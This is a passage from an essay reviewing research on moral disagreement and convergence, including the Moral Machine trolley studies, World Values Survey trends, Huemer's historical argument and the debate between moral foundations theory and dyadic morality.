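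In Philadelphia, the high-status and low-status participants differed in race and religion as well as class. All the high-status participants were white and all the low-status ones were Black. Interviewers recruited the students on a university walkway and the other adults outside a McDonald's. With only 30 people in each group, the study can show that two communities in one city disagree, but not that money or schooling is the reason.

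Different beliefs about who gets hurt don't seem to explain the disagreement. Haidt and colleagues repeated the analysis using only cases in which a participant had said both that nobody was hurt and that seeing the act would bother them. In Philadelphia, low-status adults wanted to stop or punish whoever did it in 78% of these cases, and students in 16%. This looks like a fundamental disagreement, although people may not be able to report everything that influences them. For example, one child who condemned the woman with the flag struggled to say why, and suggested that the flag might clog the drain.

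### The Moral Machine

The largest study of this kind, *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018), analysed 40 million decisions by millions of people in 233 countries and territories, collected through a website called the Moral Machine. Visitors saw a self-driving car whose brakes had failed and chose whether it should stay on course and kill one group or swerve and kill another. The groups differed in size, age, sex, fitness and social status. Some contained pets, some were passengers rather than pedestrians, and some were crossing the road illegally.

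The strongest preferences worldwide were for saving people rather than pets, more lives rather than fewer, and the young rather than the old. Countries fell into three clusters: a Western one that included North America and much of Europe, an Eastern one that included many Asian and Islamic countries, and a Southern one that consisted mostly of Latin American countries. The preference for the young was weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern cluster, which also had a weaker preference for people over pets. Differences between countries correlated with their institutions and cultural traits.

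Visitors had to favour one of the two groups even if they thought the difference between them was irrelevant, so their choices don't necessarily show whose lives they thought mattered more. In a reply published in *Nature* in 2020, the psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray reported that when people could also say that the car should treat both groups equally, most chose this for characteristics such as sex and social status. A slight preference for saving women, for example, may therefore come from people who thought that sex shouldn't matter but had to pick someone. This criticism applies less to the preference for saving more lives.

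The clusters describe countries' averages, so they don't show how much people within a country disagree. A statistical method that sorts countries into groups will also find groups even if the differences between countries are gradual.

### Three trolley cases in 42 countries

The same website had a "Classic" mode with the switch, loop and footbridge cases. Visitors saw the cases in random order and decided what a man in blue should do in each. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, analysed the answers of 70,000 people who responded to all three.

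On average across countries, 81% of respondents favoured turning the trolley in the switch case, 72% favoured turning it in the loop case, and 51% favoured pushing the man off the footbridge. The order was the same in all 42 countries. An earlier project clearly found the small difference between the switch and loop cases in only 11 of 19 countries, but its samples were much smaller.

Michael Otsuka has suggested that philosophers accept turning the trolley in loop cases because of the order in which they meet the cases. Most of these visitors also accepted turning it, although they saw the cases in random order, so order probably isn't the only reason philosophers do.

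People in different countries can rank the same actions in the same order and still disagree a lot about them. Suppose that 90% of people in one country would turn the switch and 60% would push the man, while in another country the figures are 60% and 20%. People in both countries are less willing to push the man than to turn the switch, but a majority would push him only in the first country.

Most individuals may not share the ranking that the averages show. Suppose that everyone willing to push the man is also willing to turn the switch. If 81% approve of turning the switch and 51% approve of pushing the man, then 51% accept both acts, 30% accept only the switch, and 19% reject both. The difference between the averages then comes entirely from the 30% who accept only the switch, while the other 70% give the same answer in both cases.

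Approval rates varied between countries. People in China and Japan were much less willing to sacrifice one person than people in the United States. But Awad and colleagues note that the United States is among the most willing Western countries, and that China and Japan are among the least willing Eastern ones. Comparing only these countries exaggerates the difference between East and West.

The researchers suggest that part of the variation comes from *relational mobility*, or how easily people in a society can form new relationships. Other experiments, all in Western countries, have found that people have less trust in someone who would sacrifice one life to save several. This loss of trust should matter more in places where people can't easily find new friends. Approval of all three sacrifices was higher in countries with more relational mobility, with correlations between 0.56 and 0.67.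 Most of this pattern came from Asian countries. One of the researchers, Iyad Rahwan, said in a press release from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development that it was too early to infer a clear causal link.

If the explanation is right, some of the disagreement between countries comes from social pressure, and it might shrink if people could reflect without worrying about their reputations. But we can't tell how their answers would change. People who fear losing friends may be hiding their approval of the sacrifice, or they may have come to find it unthinkable.

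The sample is far from representative. Of the roughly 20,000 visitors who described themselves, 75% were men, 75% were younger than 32 and 73% were college-educated. On average they were also secular and left-leaning, like the philosophers in the PhilPapers survey. But only about 28% of the philosophers who took a side would push the man, compared with 51% in this sample. The visitors' youth may partly explain the difference. Awad and colleagues cite evidence that acceptance of such sacrifices has risen to between 45% and 60% among people born after 1990.

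### Force and intention in 45 countries

People may object to pushing the man because it uses his death as a means, because it requires physical force, or for both reasons. In *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma*, Bago, Kovacs and colleagues (2022) tried to separate these explanations by surveying 27,502 people in 45 countries. They sorted the countries into the Moral Machine's three clusters. Each person rated one trolley case, and then a similar case about a speedboat, from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 9 (completely acceptable).

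Bago and colleagues measured the effect of force by comparing two ways of killing the man on the footbridge, shoving him off with a pole and dropping him with a switch. They measured the effect of intention by comparing dropping him to the ordinary switch case, where the death is a side effect. They also tested whether force and intention together lower ratings by more than the sum of their separate effects. The table shows by how many points each lowered the average rating in the trolley cases.

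| Cluster | Force | Intention | Extra fall when both are present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern | 0.85 | 0.99 | None found |
| Southern | 1.10 | 1.47 | 1.00 (inconclusive) |
| Western | 0.59 | 1.46 | 1.23 |

Force and intention each made the act less acceptable in every cluster, including in the speedboat cases. The extra effect of combining them was clear only in the Western cluster. It could have gone undetected in the others, because Bago and colleagues had planned for 1,800 people per cluster in this part of the study but ended up with 323 in the Eastern cluster and 690 in the Southern one.

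The numbers fell so low because Bago and colleagues excluded 81% of participants from the main analysis, most often because they already knew such dilemmas. In the Eastern cluster, 19% of people found the material confusing, compared with 9% in the Western one. When Bago and colleagues included everyone, they found strong evidence for the combined effect in the Eastern and Southern clusters too, but only in the trolley cases.

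*Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, reports that people in all 45 countries found the sacrifice more acceptable in the switch case than in the footbridge case. Bago and colleagues' participants were mostly women, while the Moral Machine's visitors were mostly men, so the shared ranking probably doesn't depend on respondents' sex. But both samples were young and educated. In another study the review describes, indigenous people in the remote Yalimo valley in Papua were less inclined to favour the greater good than Canadians were.

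Awad and colleagues think that basic features of human thinking, rather than cultural norms, explain why the order is the same everywhere. *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* objects that they have no evidence for this. The shared order alone can't settle the question, since every society has norms about violence and these norms could be similar.

Even if the order comes from human nature, it may not be accurate. It is hard to see why killing a man with a pole should be worse than killing him with a switch if the intention and the result are the same. If it isn't worse, people all over the world share a bias, and better reasoning would change their judgment.

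### How much of the disagreement is between countries?

*Between-group variance* is the share of all variation in answers that comes from differences between group averages. Suppose 80% of people approve of an act in one country and 60% in another of the same size. If we count approval as 1 and disapproval as 0, the overall average is 0.7 and the total variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Each country's average is 0.1 away from the overall average, so differences between the countries contribute 0.1² = 0.01 to the total variance. Nationality therefore accounts for 0.01/0.21, or about 5%, of the variation in people's answers.

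The table shows this calculation for three pairs of equal-sized groups. Its last two columns give the chance that two people picked at random agree.

| Approval in the two groups | Variation between groups | Two people from the same group agree | Two people from different groups agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 60% | 5% | 60% | 56% |
| 90% and 50% | 19% | 66% | 50% |
| 80% and 10% | 49% | 75% | 26% |

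In the first row, knowing that two people come from different countries barely changes the chance that they agree. The last row uses real figures from Philadelphia, where 80% of low-status adults and 10% of students thought that the family who ate their dog should be stopped or punished. So group membership can explain much of the disagreement, but only when the gap between groups is very large.

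Smaller gaps can still matter for politics. If 60% of people in one country and 40% in another approve of euthanasia, nationality accounts for only 4% of the variation in opinion, but majority votes would produce opposite laws. The two countries would have a real dispute, even though 40% of people in each agree with the majority in the other.

This limits how much agreement people could reach by overcoming the influence of their national cultures. If everyone in the 80% and 60% countries answered as though they had grown up in a single country with 70% approval, two people picked at random would still agree 58% of the time. To agree much more often, people would have to resolve disputes with others in their own country.

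Some of the variation within countries is noise, though. Order effects and similar accidents make people in the same country look more divided than they are. Without this noise, nationality would account for more than 5% of the remaining variation.

### Knobe's dispute with Stich and Machery

Early work in experimental philosophy, which studies people's judgments about philosophical cases, seemed to show that these judgments differed greatly between cultures. In 2019 the philosopher Joshua Knobe argued that the evidence now suggests the opposite. Researchers had repeatedly discovered a surprising pattern in one group's intuitions and then found the same pattern in other groups. Knobe cited 30 studies with such results, covering many parts of philosophy, not only ethics. He thought philosophers should try to explain why intuitions are so stable.

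Stephen Stich and Edouard Machery replied that Knobe's picture of both experimental philosophy and cultural psychology was badly misleading. They pointed to many studies that report differences between demographic groups, and argued that these differences still raise a problem for philosophers who use their own intuitions as evidence.

The dispute depends partly on what must stay the same for intuitions to count as stable. In the trolley studies, force and intention made the sacrifice less acceptable in every cluster, which supports Knobe if stability means that people everywhere respond to the same features of a case. But approval of each sacrifice varied a good deal from country to country, so the studies support Stich and Machery if stability means that people everywhere reach the same verdict.

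Verdicts matter more for convergence than a shared ranking of the cases. People who all feel that pushing the man is worse than turning the switch have a common consideration to start an argument from. But they still have to decide whether pushing him is bad enough that they should let five people die instead, and in the average country in Awad and colleagues' trolley study, people split almost exactly in half on that question.

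## Whether national values have drawn together over time

The World Values Survey has asked people in many countries the same questions since 1981, making it one of the few sources that can show whether differences between countries are shrinking. The trolley studies can't show this because they compare countries at a single moment.

### How the survey works

The survey runs in rounds called waves. In each, researchers question a new sample of adults chosen to resemble the population of each participating country. By 2022 they had completed seven waves and questioned about 450,000 people in 105 countries. Respondents use a ten-point scale to rate how justifiable they find things such as divorce and abortion, and choose up to five qualities, such as obedience, that they think children should learn. Some questions, such as how much confidence people have in churches, have less to do with morality.

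The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel summarised the answers in a two-axis map, described in the World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023). One axis, from traditional to secular-rational values, measures how large a role religion plays in a society. The other, from survival to self-expression values, measures how freely people plan their lives without regard to family obligations. The Institute for Futures Studies' *World Values Survey* also places respect for authority at the traditional end, and trust and quality of life at the self-expression end. Each country appears as a point based on its average answers.

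According to the World Values Survey, as populations become richer and better educated, live longer and have fewer children, later generations grow more secular and value self-expression more. Other researchers found a similar shift in 39 of 53 countries between 1960 and 2011. *Global Cultural Change and Anxiety in Children and Adolescents* cites their result but notes that some cultures seem to be moving the other way.

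Even if values shifted in the same direction everywhere, countries would not necessarily become more alike. The World Values Survey reports that countries' relative positions have stayed remarkably stable. *Is modernization widening cultural differences?* (Talhelm, 2026) points out that Inglehart himself expected societies to follow "parallel trajectories" and doubted that modernisation would produce a single world culture in the foreseeable future.

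### Growing gaps between countries

In 2024, Joshua Jackson and Danila Medvedev used the survey to test whether national values had converged. They analysed the answers of 406,185 people, from the 76 countries that had taken part in at least two waves, to 40 questions about values that every wave had included. They converted the answers to a scale from 0 to 1 and averaged them for each country. For each question, they then measured how widely the national averages were spread (their standard deviation). They also measured how far each country was from the world median across all the questions.

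Both measures rose between 1981 and 2022. The averages moved further apart on 27 of the 40 questions, and Talhelm puts the overall increase in spread at 28%. The spread grew by 141% on whether homosexuality is justifiable, 94% on prostitution, 61% on euthanasia and 42% on the importance of obedience in children. Countries diverged most on these four questions and on divorce, suicide and abortion. All seven are about how far individuals may depart from what their family or community expects. Questions closely related to religion and tradition did not reliably diverge more than others.

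Two countries can move in the same direction while the gap between them widens. Canada and Hong Kong did so on whether homosexuality is justifiable:

| | 2000 | 2020 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 0.49 | 0.74 | +0.25 |
| Hong Kong | 0.29 | 0.44 | +0.15 |
| Gap | 0.20 | 0.30 | +0.10 |

Both places became more accepting, but Canada started higher and changed faster, so the gap between them grew by half. Wealth can't explain this, since GDP per head rose from about $25,000 to about $50,000 in both.

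A gap like this can't grow forever, because the scale stops at 1. If, for illustration, each place kept changing at its past pace, Canada would reach 1 in about 2041, when Hong Kong would be at 0.60, and Hong Kong would reach 1 in the 2090s. The divergence since 1981 could be an early stage of convergence, in which some countries changed first and others will follow.

Among the 33 countries surveyed in all three decades, values grew further apart between the 1990s and the 2000s but not between the 2000s and the 2010s. This gives some support to the idea that the gap will close as some countries catch up with others. However, average answers to the seven most divergent questions hardly changed in Asia and Africa as a whole, and some countries moved further away. The share of Pakistanis who named obedience as an important quality in children rose from 32% to 49%, while among Australians it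 fell from 39% to 18%.

Differences between countries can also grow without people disagreeing more overall. The gap between Australia and Pakistan on obedience grew from 7 points to 31. Yet the chance that a random Australian and a random Pakistani would agree fell only from 54% to 51%, because Pakistanis had become almost evenly split. The chance that two random Australians would agree rose from 52% to 70%. If the two countries were the same size, the chance that two random people from the combined population would agree would have risen from 54% to 55%. These are illustrative calculations for one pair of countries, but Jackson and Medvedev also found no general trend in how much people within countries disagree.

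### Wealth, region and the Chinese provinces

Richer countries had more unusual values. Inequality, globalisation, political rights and distance from the equator did not predict unusual values once Jackson and Medvedev took wealth into account. But the link with wealth was clear in Europe and absent in Asia and Africa. Countries with similar incomes tended to have similar values throughout the period, while geographic closeness became a better predictor of similarity. Values seem to have converged within regions and diverged between them, mainly because rich Western countries moved away from the rest.

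The survey added countries over the years, which could make values appear to diverge if the added countries were more varied. Jackson and Medvedev found the same divergence among only the countries that had taken part in at least three, four or five waves. A different set of questions might still give a different result.

Talhelm thinks that modernisation sometimes gives people resources that they use in ways that reflect the values they already have. He cites Jackson and Medvedev's results and adds evidence from China. Rice farming requires neighbours to share irrigation and labour, and regions that historically grew rice are more collectivist than regions that grew wheat. He measured collectivism by census figures such as how many people live alone or in three-generation households. The correlation between collectivism and rice farming rose from 0.18 in 1982 to 0.38 in 2020, although average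 incomes had grown about a hundredfold and the rice provinces had grown slightly faster than the wheat ones.

This evidence only weakly supports divergence. China has only about 30 provinces, so a change of that size could easily be due to chance. People may also live alone because of jobs or housing rather than values. Talhelm's worldwide evidence comes from the same data as Jackson and Medvedev's, so it doesn't independently confirm their result. He also accepts that modernisation has made countries more alike in some ways, for example by lowering birth rates and raising divorce rates.

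### Huemer's historical argument

Forty years is a short period in the history of morality. Huemer (2016), in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, looks at several centuries and sees societies all over the world converging on liberal values, by which he means treating people as moral equals, respecting the dignity of the individual, and opposing needless violence and coercion. Most supporters of today's political parties, left or right, could accept these values.

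Huemer's clearest example is slavery. Many societies accepted it for most of history, and Aristotle described the just acquisition of slaves as a kind of hunting or war. Over the past two centuries, every country has made it illegal. Women could not vote even in democracies until fairly recently, and the United States had openly racist laws until the 1960s. By modern standards, no country was a real democracy in 1800, and about half are now. He also cites the decline of torture, conquest and murder, and argues that people's beliefs changed along with their behaviour.

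He thinks moral realism explains this best. On his account, people have some ability to recognise moral truths, though culture, emotion and self-interest distort their judgment. In every generation a few people are slightly less biased than the rest, and they persuade others to improve their views a little. John Locke, for example, argued for tolerating other religions but not atheists, and later reformers extended toleration to atheists. Over centuries, many such changes could bring societies with very different starting points to similar views, just as people whose ancestors had different creation stories now agree about the age of the Earth.

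The argument depends on how hard it is to explain the trend in other ways. Biological evolution is too slow to account for changes that took a few generations. Huemer argues that chance is also a poor explanation, because attitudes to many different issues moved in the same direction for centuries in almost every society.

The survey data don't refute Huemer's claim, since his theory allows progress to be slow and uneven, but they do make the trend look less universal. He counts softer attitudes to adultery as part of the trend, yet countries have recently moved apart on some questions, including ones about sex and family. Laws can also converge more than behaviour does, since slavery persists in places where it is illegal.

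### Rival explanations

Forethought's essay suggests that liberal values may have spread because of historical accidents. If China had industrialised first, or Germany had won the Second World War, different values might have spread instead. *Explaining historical moral convergence* (Hopster, 2019) similarly argues that societies pushed each other in the same direction through example, negotiation and force. Britain pressed other countries to give up slavery, and governments negotiated the Universal Declaration of Human Rights at the United Nations. The slavery bans in nearly 200 countries are therefore not that many independent judgments that slavery is wrong, just as 1,000 philosophers with the same training do not provide 1,000 independent opinions.

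Campaigners for women's rights and for racial equality also borrowed each other's arguments, which makes it less surprising that attitudes to both changed in the same direction. But as Hopster admits, this mutual influence doesn't explain why the direction was liberal. Huemer can say that the liberal side had better arguments, while someone who thinks the change was a historical accident can attribute it to that side's stronger navies.

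*Economic conditions.* Industrial societies may favour liberal values because societies with those values do better economically. Hopster uses this idea to explain the timing of abolition. People made moral arguments against slavery long before the abolitionists succeeded, and he cites historical work by Nigel Pleasants suggesting that abolitionists succeeded when wage labour offered a competitive alternative. If people abolished slavery because they recognised that it was unjust, it is hard to see why that recognition had so little effect earlier.

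Huemer objects that this requires a coincidence, since slavery, dictatorship, torture and the exclusion of women would all have had to become less useful at about the same time. Hopster replies that industrialisation and global trade could have been a common cause. A realist can also explain the timing, because people may have found it easier to see that slavery was wrong once they no longer needed it. Economic change would then have removed a bias, but we can't tell from the history of abolition alone whether it did.

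Canada and Hong Kong had similar economic growth but quite different changes in values, which counts against a purely economic explanation. Economic conditions could still matter if their effects depend on a society's existing culture.

People and governments have reasons to adopt the views of those they trade with or fear. The Mormon Church endorsed polygamy until 1890, when its president, under intense pressure from the US government, announced a revelation that prohibited it. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. Views that people adopt for convenience can become sincere, especially among their children.

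Pressure on governments should produce more agreement in official positions than in private survey answers. This is roughly what we find. Every country bans slavery and most dictatorships claim to be democratic, while people's views on divorce and homosexuality have moved apart. The comparison is loose, though, because the laws and the survey questions cover different topics.

Hopster adds that people dislike being inconsistent. Someone who grants a right to one group comes under pressure to grant it to others, unless she can point to a relevant difference between them. This would explain how reasoning contributed to past moral change without assuming that there are moral truths to discover. But people can also restore consistency by taking the right away from the first group.

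Together, the rival explanations account for the timing and unevenness of the trend better than Huemer's does. The trend is therefore only weak evidence that moral insight played a part, though the rival explanations don't rule it out.

### Why the trend looks like progress

The World Values Survey describes humanity as being in the middle of an "emancipatory moral progression", and a press release published by idw about the map calls the trend moral progress. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that modern values shape our own, so we would probably approve of whatever values history had produced. If authoritarian values had spread around the world instead, people raised with them would likely see that as progress too.

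This objection challenges the accuracy of the beliefs people converged on, not the convergence itself. Huemer answers that liberal values don't look like the product of bias. We would expect culture and evolution to make people favour their own group, but liberalism requires them to treat outsiders as equals. This is a reason to trust liberal values somewhat more than their rivals, but only if favouring one's own group is a bias, which someone who values loyalty would dispute.

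Even people with modern values can find examples of moral decline. Factory farming did not exist in 1900, but by 2025 it was killing more than 70 billion land animals a year. Moorhouse and MacAskill also consider how the last two centuries might look to a total utilitarian, who wants the greatest total wellbeing and therefore thinks it good to create more happy people. If American women had continued to have at least four children on average, the United States would now have more than a billion people. On this view, the move to smaller families may have been an enormous loss, though hardly anyone counts it as a modern moral failure.

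### If human labour loses its economic value

Moorhouse and MacAskill raise the possibility that AI will eventually leave human labour with no economic value. The explanations of past convergence make different predictions about what would happen to the liberal trend:

| Explanation | Prediction once human labour has no economic value |
|---|---|
| Moral insight | The trend continues, if reformers can still persuade people with power |
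| One wave of influence | The trend depends on who is powerful and what they value |
| Economic conditions | The trend loses its main support and may reverse |
| Pressure to conform | The trend continues only while groups need each other's trade or fear conflict, and liberal groups set the standard |
| Consistency | People keep extending their principles to new cases, but not necessarily in a liberal direction |

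The economic explanation has the most worrying implication. If governments granted rights partly because they needed educated and willing workers, they would lose that reason once machines did the work. Workers would also lose the power to strike, which helped some groups win their rights. The habits and laws of the liberal period might last for a while without the conditions that supported them, but nobody knows how long.

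Only the explanation from moral insight clearly predicts further progress toward accurate views, and that progress might come too late to affect the decisions that shape the long-term future. In Huemer's account, reformers move society a short way in each generation, and he expects large changes to take centuries. If people make those decisions soon after AI transforms the economy, they will rely on whatever values they have by then.

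## Whether liberals and conservatives differ in basic values or in perceived harm

People in the same country can disagree about morality as sharply as people on different continents. In the United States, liberals (people on the political left) and conservatives disagree about issues such as abortion, immigration and policing. Psychologists have offered two main explanations. According to *moral foundations theory*, moral judgment draws on several distinct concerns, such as care, loyalty, authority and purity, and people weigh these concerns differently. According to the *theory of dyadic morality*, all moral judgment compares an act with one template, an agent harming a vulnerable victim, and people disagree because they see different victims.

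If moral foundations theory is right, political disagreement seems fundamental, since better information may not change how much weight someone gives to loyalty. The theory of dyadic morality seems to offer more hope of agreement, because people can often find out who gets hurt.

### Moral foundations theory

Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph proposed moral foundations theory in 2004, after searching anthropology and evolutionary psychology for concerns found in many cultures. To count as a foundation, a concern should be common when people judge others' behaviour, produce an immediate feeling, appear in many cultures, and have an evolutionary explanation. There should also be evidence that people are born prepared to acquire it.

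The foundations are meant to explain why customs differ so much. In one study in India, Brahmins thought it immoral for a son to cut his hair or eat meat in the ten days after his father's death, because this broke rules about the pollution that death causes. Most Westerners have no such rule, but they may feel something similar about someone spitting in a church. On this theory, everyone starts with a capacity to care about purity, and each culture develops it differently or hardly at all.

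Most of the evidence comes from the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, described in *Mapping the Moral Domain* (Graham, Nosek and colleagues, 2011). Respondents rate how relevant a consideration is when they decide whether something is right or wrong and, on other items, how strongly they agree with a moral statement.

| Foundation | Sample item | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Care | Whether someone suffered emotionally | Relevance |
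| Fairness | Whether some people were treated differently from others | Relevance |
| Loyalty | Whether someone's action showed love for their country | Relevance |
| Authority | All children need to learn respect for authority | Agreement |
| Purity | People should not do disgusting things, even if no one is harmed | Agreement |

People can weigh these concerns differently. If a soldier reports his comrades for beating a prisoner, two people may agree that the beating was cruel, but one may think he was right to report it while the other thinks loyalty required him to deal with it privately.

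The theory also gives a reason to doubt that reflection would change much. Haidt thinks people recognise right and wrong much as they recognise beauty, and make up reasons afterwards if someone asks for them. He thinks reasoning can change moral judgments, but mainly when people talk to each other. A person who reflected alone for years might only get better at defending what she already felt.

### Differences between liberals and conservatives

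Haidt and Graham (2007) claimed in *When morality opposes justice* that, as a first approximation, liberals value virtues based on care and fairness, while conservatives value virtues based on all five moral foundations. On this view, conservatives have many moral concerns that liberals don't recognise as moral.

Graham, Haidt and Nosek (2009), in *Liberals and Conservatives Rely on Different Sets of Moral Foundations*, tested this in four ways. They asked people how relevant each kind of concern was to their moral judgments, and how far they agreed with particular moral statements. They also asked 8,193 people how much money it would take for them to do unpleasant things, such as kicking a dog in the head, with the option of refusing at any price. Finally, they counted words related to each foundation in sermons from liberal and conservative churches.

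Liberals consistently relied more on care and fairness than on the other three foundations, while conservatives relied on all five more equally. This claim is weaker than the one from 2007, because liberals can give loyalty or purity less weight without regarding them as morally irrelevant. But a difference in weights is enough to produce lasting disagreement. Because the four studies used several methods, the pattern is less likely to come from the wording of one questionnaire, although all four classify moral concerns by the theory's own categories.

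*Moral foundations and political orientation* (2021), a meta-analysis by Kivikangas and colleagues, combined the results of many such studies. According to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, they found some basic moral differences between liberals and conservatives, but these were less clear-cut than earlier work had suggested and less consistent across regions, countries and political cultures.

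One reason is that "left" and "right" mean different things to different people. Someone can favour both free markets and gay marriage, and Kivikangas and colleagues found that the links between politics and moral foundations depended on whether researchers asked about social or economic politics. They caution that the studies they combined drew on similar populations. Most of these were American, as Castilla-Estévez points out in *Moral foundations, political identity and culture outside the USA*, so the meta-analysis mostly describes the culture in which the pattern first appeared.

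People's moral foundations may also be less stable than the theory's name suggests. A study quoted on the website for Haidt's book The Righteous Mind found that individuals' scores changed substantially over time and that these changes did little to explain changes in their political attitudes. It also found little evidence that people inherit their scores. Haidt, who had reviewed an earlier version of the study, replied that its first round of measurements was too poor to support these conclusions. If he is right, the scores may have changed because the questionnaire was unreliable rather than because people's values changed.

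### Does the questionnaire measure the same thing everywhere?

We can compare two countries' scores only if people with the same moral concerns would give the same answers in both. Suppose a translator renders "disgusting" with a word that people mostly use for spoiled food. Respondents who read that translation may agree less with the purity item than Americans do, even if they care about purity just as much. Researchers check for such problems by testing whether the items group together the same way in each country. If the items don't, the scores may not mean the same thing.

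The original questionnaire does badly on this test. Researchers gave a 20-item version to students in 27 countries and tried to fit a five-foundation model to their answers. In each of the first nine countries they analysed, the model produced an estimated correlation of more than 1 between at least two foundations. No real correlation can exceed 1, and such an estimate usually means that a model has more categories than the answers can support. When they pooled the data from these countries, only half of the items were most closely associated with the foundation they were supposed to measure.

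This doesn't show that the foundations are an American invention. The short questionnaire had only four items for each foundation, everyone saw the items in the same order, and a typical country had about 300 students. But two other questionnaires worked better with the same students, so the sample can't be the whole explanation.

Atari, Haidt and colleagues acknowledge these problems in *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (2023). ("WEIRD" stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic.) They add that Iranians and Americans respond to the items so differently that researchers can't directly compare their raw scores. In most of the less Western populations, the items on care and fairness fit together especially poorly, which is awkward for the theory because almost everyone is supposed to share these concerns.

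An older comparison found that people in Asia cared more about loyalty and purity than people in Western countries, and very slightly more about care, fairness and authority. Even ignoring the measurement problems, these differences were small. Differences between men and women, or between liberals and conservatives in the same country, could be larger. The respondents had all found an American website and answered in English, so those in Asia may have been unusually Westernised.

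### The revised questionnaire

Atari and colleagues wrote a new questionnaire and tested it in local languages. Their three studies included 8,672 people from 25 populations. Their main change was to split fairness into two foundations. *Equality* is concern that people receive equal treatment and equal shares, and *proportionality* is concern that people receive what they deserve for their effort or merit.

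A person can want to reduce inequality and also want hard workers to earn more, or care little about either, so equality and proportionality are not opposite ends of one scale. A researcher who measures fairness with a single score might conclude that one side in a tax dispute cares less about fairness when it has a different idea of what fairness requires.

The new questionnaire worked well across the 19 populations in the largest study, and a later study in Türkiye also found that the six foundations fitted people's answers. These results make it more likely that people in many cultures distinguish these concerns. But scores in the Turkish study were only weakly related to how generous and cooperative people were when real money was at stake, so they may be weak evidence of moral motivation.

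Atari and colleagues also examined how the foundations were related to each other and to things like religion and politics. These relationships varied between populations, as did which foundations were most influential. So concern for purity may relate to a person's other views differently in another country than it does in the United States. Atari and colleagues think this supports a pluralistic view of morality, on which people have several separate moral concerns that cultures combine in different ways. It also means we can't assume that the American division between left and right is universal.

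### The theory of dyadic morality

The psychologist Kurt Gray and several colleagues have developed the main alternative. They accept that people talk about loyalty, authority and purity, but think people condemn violations of these values because they see the violations as harmful.

The theory has four parts:

1. People have a mental template of a typical wrong, in which an agent intentionally harms a victim (or "patient") who is vulnerable to suffering. It is called *dyadic* because it involves two parties.
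2. People compare acts with this template. The more clearly an act seems to involve an intention, some damage and a vulnerable victim, the more immoral it seems.
3. What matters is the harm that people perceive, whether or not an outside observer would agree. A parent who thinks pornography damages children's souls perceives harm, and someone who doesn't believe in souls may not.
4. The comparison also works in reverse. Once an act seems wrong, people tend to fill in the missing parts of the template, so they look for a victim and usually find one.

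Offensive acts meant to be harmless are an important test of whether moral judgment depends on perceived harm. In *The Myth of Harmless Wrongs in Moral Cognition* (2014), Gray, Chelsea Schein and Adrian Ward reported that people saw victims even in these acts, and were more likely to do so when they had to answer quickly. This counts against the idea that people invent victims only to justify their judgments, since inventing a justification should take time. In 2015, Schein and Gray argued from several further studies that perceived harm is central to how both liberals and conservatives judge offences against loyalty and purity.

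But in the harmless-offence experiments in Brazil and the United States, many people said that nobody was hurt and still condemned the act. A defender of dyadic morality can reply that they sensed a harm they couldn't name. This may be true, but the defender then needs evidence that they sensed it, other than the condemnation it is supposed to explain. Otherwise no answer people gave could count against the theory.

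### Assumptions of vulnerability

If everyone judges by harm, the frequent disagreements between liberals and conservatives still need explaining. In *Liberals and Conservatives See Different Victims* (2026), Womick, Kubin and colleagues, including Gray, propose that the two sides have different *assumptions of vulnerability*, or beliefs about who or what is especially susceptible to harm and mistreatment. The paper reports twelve studies, with more than 6,000 participants according to Manne (2026) in *Management study finds political battles stem from opposing views*.

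In the first main study, 400 people judged six scenarios, including students burning an American flag and officials detaining illegal immigrants at the border, and rated how vulnerable the target of each act was. Dolan (2026) reports in *New psychology research pinpoints a key factor separating liberal and conservative morality* that these ratings predicted people's moral judgments better than their politics did.

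Womick and colleagues then concentrated on four clusters of targets:

| Cluster | Examples | Who rates it as more vulnerable |
|---|---|---|
| The Environment | Nature and the climate | Liberals |
| The Othered | Immigrants, transgender people | Liberals |
| The Powerful | Police officers, chief executives | Conservatives |
| The Divine | God, the Bible, a church | Conservatives |

A study of 932 people found this pattern, as did another of 1,832 religious Americans, who gave higher ratings for the Divine. It also appeared when 403 people read only abstract definitions of the clusters, so it wasn't just a reaction to loaded words like "immigrants" or "police".

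Liberals tended to divide the world into vulnerable and nearly invulnerable groups, while conservatives saw vulnerability as more evenly spread and more dependent on individual circumstances. Manne writes that conservatives view all of these groups as equally vulnerable, but Dolan's more detailed account contradicts this. Even people on the far right rated transgender people and immigrants as more vulnerable than police officers and chief executives, but by a smaller margin than people on the far left did.

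Womick suggests that this shared ranking might help people find common ground. It might, but people who share a ranking can still reach opposite verdicts, as they did in the trolley studies. Suppose a liberal rates immigrants' vulnerability at 4.5 out of 5 and police officers' at 1.5, while a conservative rates them at 3.5 and 3. If both add a point to the officers' side because the officers are enforcing the law, the liberal still sides with the immigrants, by 4.5 to 2.5, but the conservative sides with the officers, by 4 to 3.5.

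Several other studies tested whether the ratings measure something real. When 920 people completed the survey twice, a week apart, their ratings were very stable. Another 278 people saw a word related to one of the clusters, followed by an ambiguous symbol, and guessed whether the symbol stood for something vulnerable. Their guesses were closely related to the ratings they gave openly. Another 186 people chose between pairs of charities, such as a climate fund and a fund for police survivors, knowing that the researchers would donate real money. They tended to choose the charity for the group they thought more vulnerable. This connects the ratings with motivation, although participants weren't giving up their own money.

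### Comparing the two theories as predictors

Womick and colleagues also compared assumptions of vulnerability with moral foundations. They asked 484 people about eight controversial issues, including transgender rights and the regulation of health insurance, and measured their ideology, foundations and assumptions of vulnerability. The assumptions helped predict people's positions even after allowing for the foundations. They were much stronger predictors than the foundations on issues about the environment and marginalised groups. Across the whole paper, assumptions of vulnerability "usually" explained the link between ideology and moral judgment better than the foundations did.

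The comparison favours vulnerability partly because the questions about it are more specific. Asking someone how vulnerable transgender people are to mistreatment is close to asking what she thinks about transgender rights, whereas asking whether she values compassion or respect for authority is much more general. We would expect her answer to the specific question to predict her opinion better, but this wouldn't show that her general values had no influence on that opinion. A fairer test would compare vulnerability with equally specific questions about foundations, such as whether a policy is disloyal or disrespectful.

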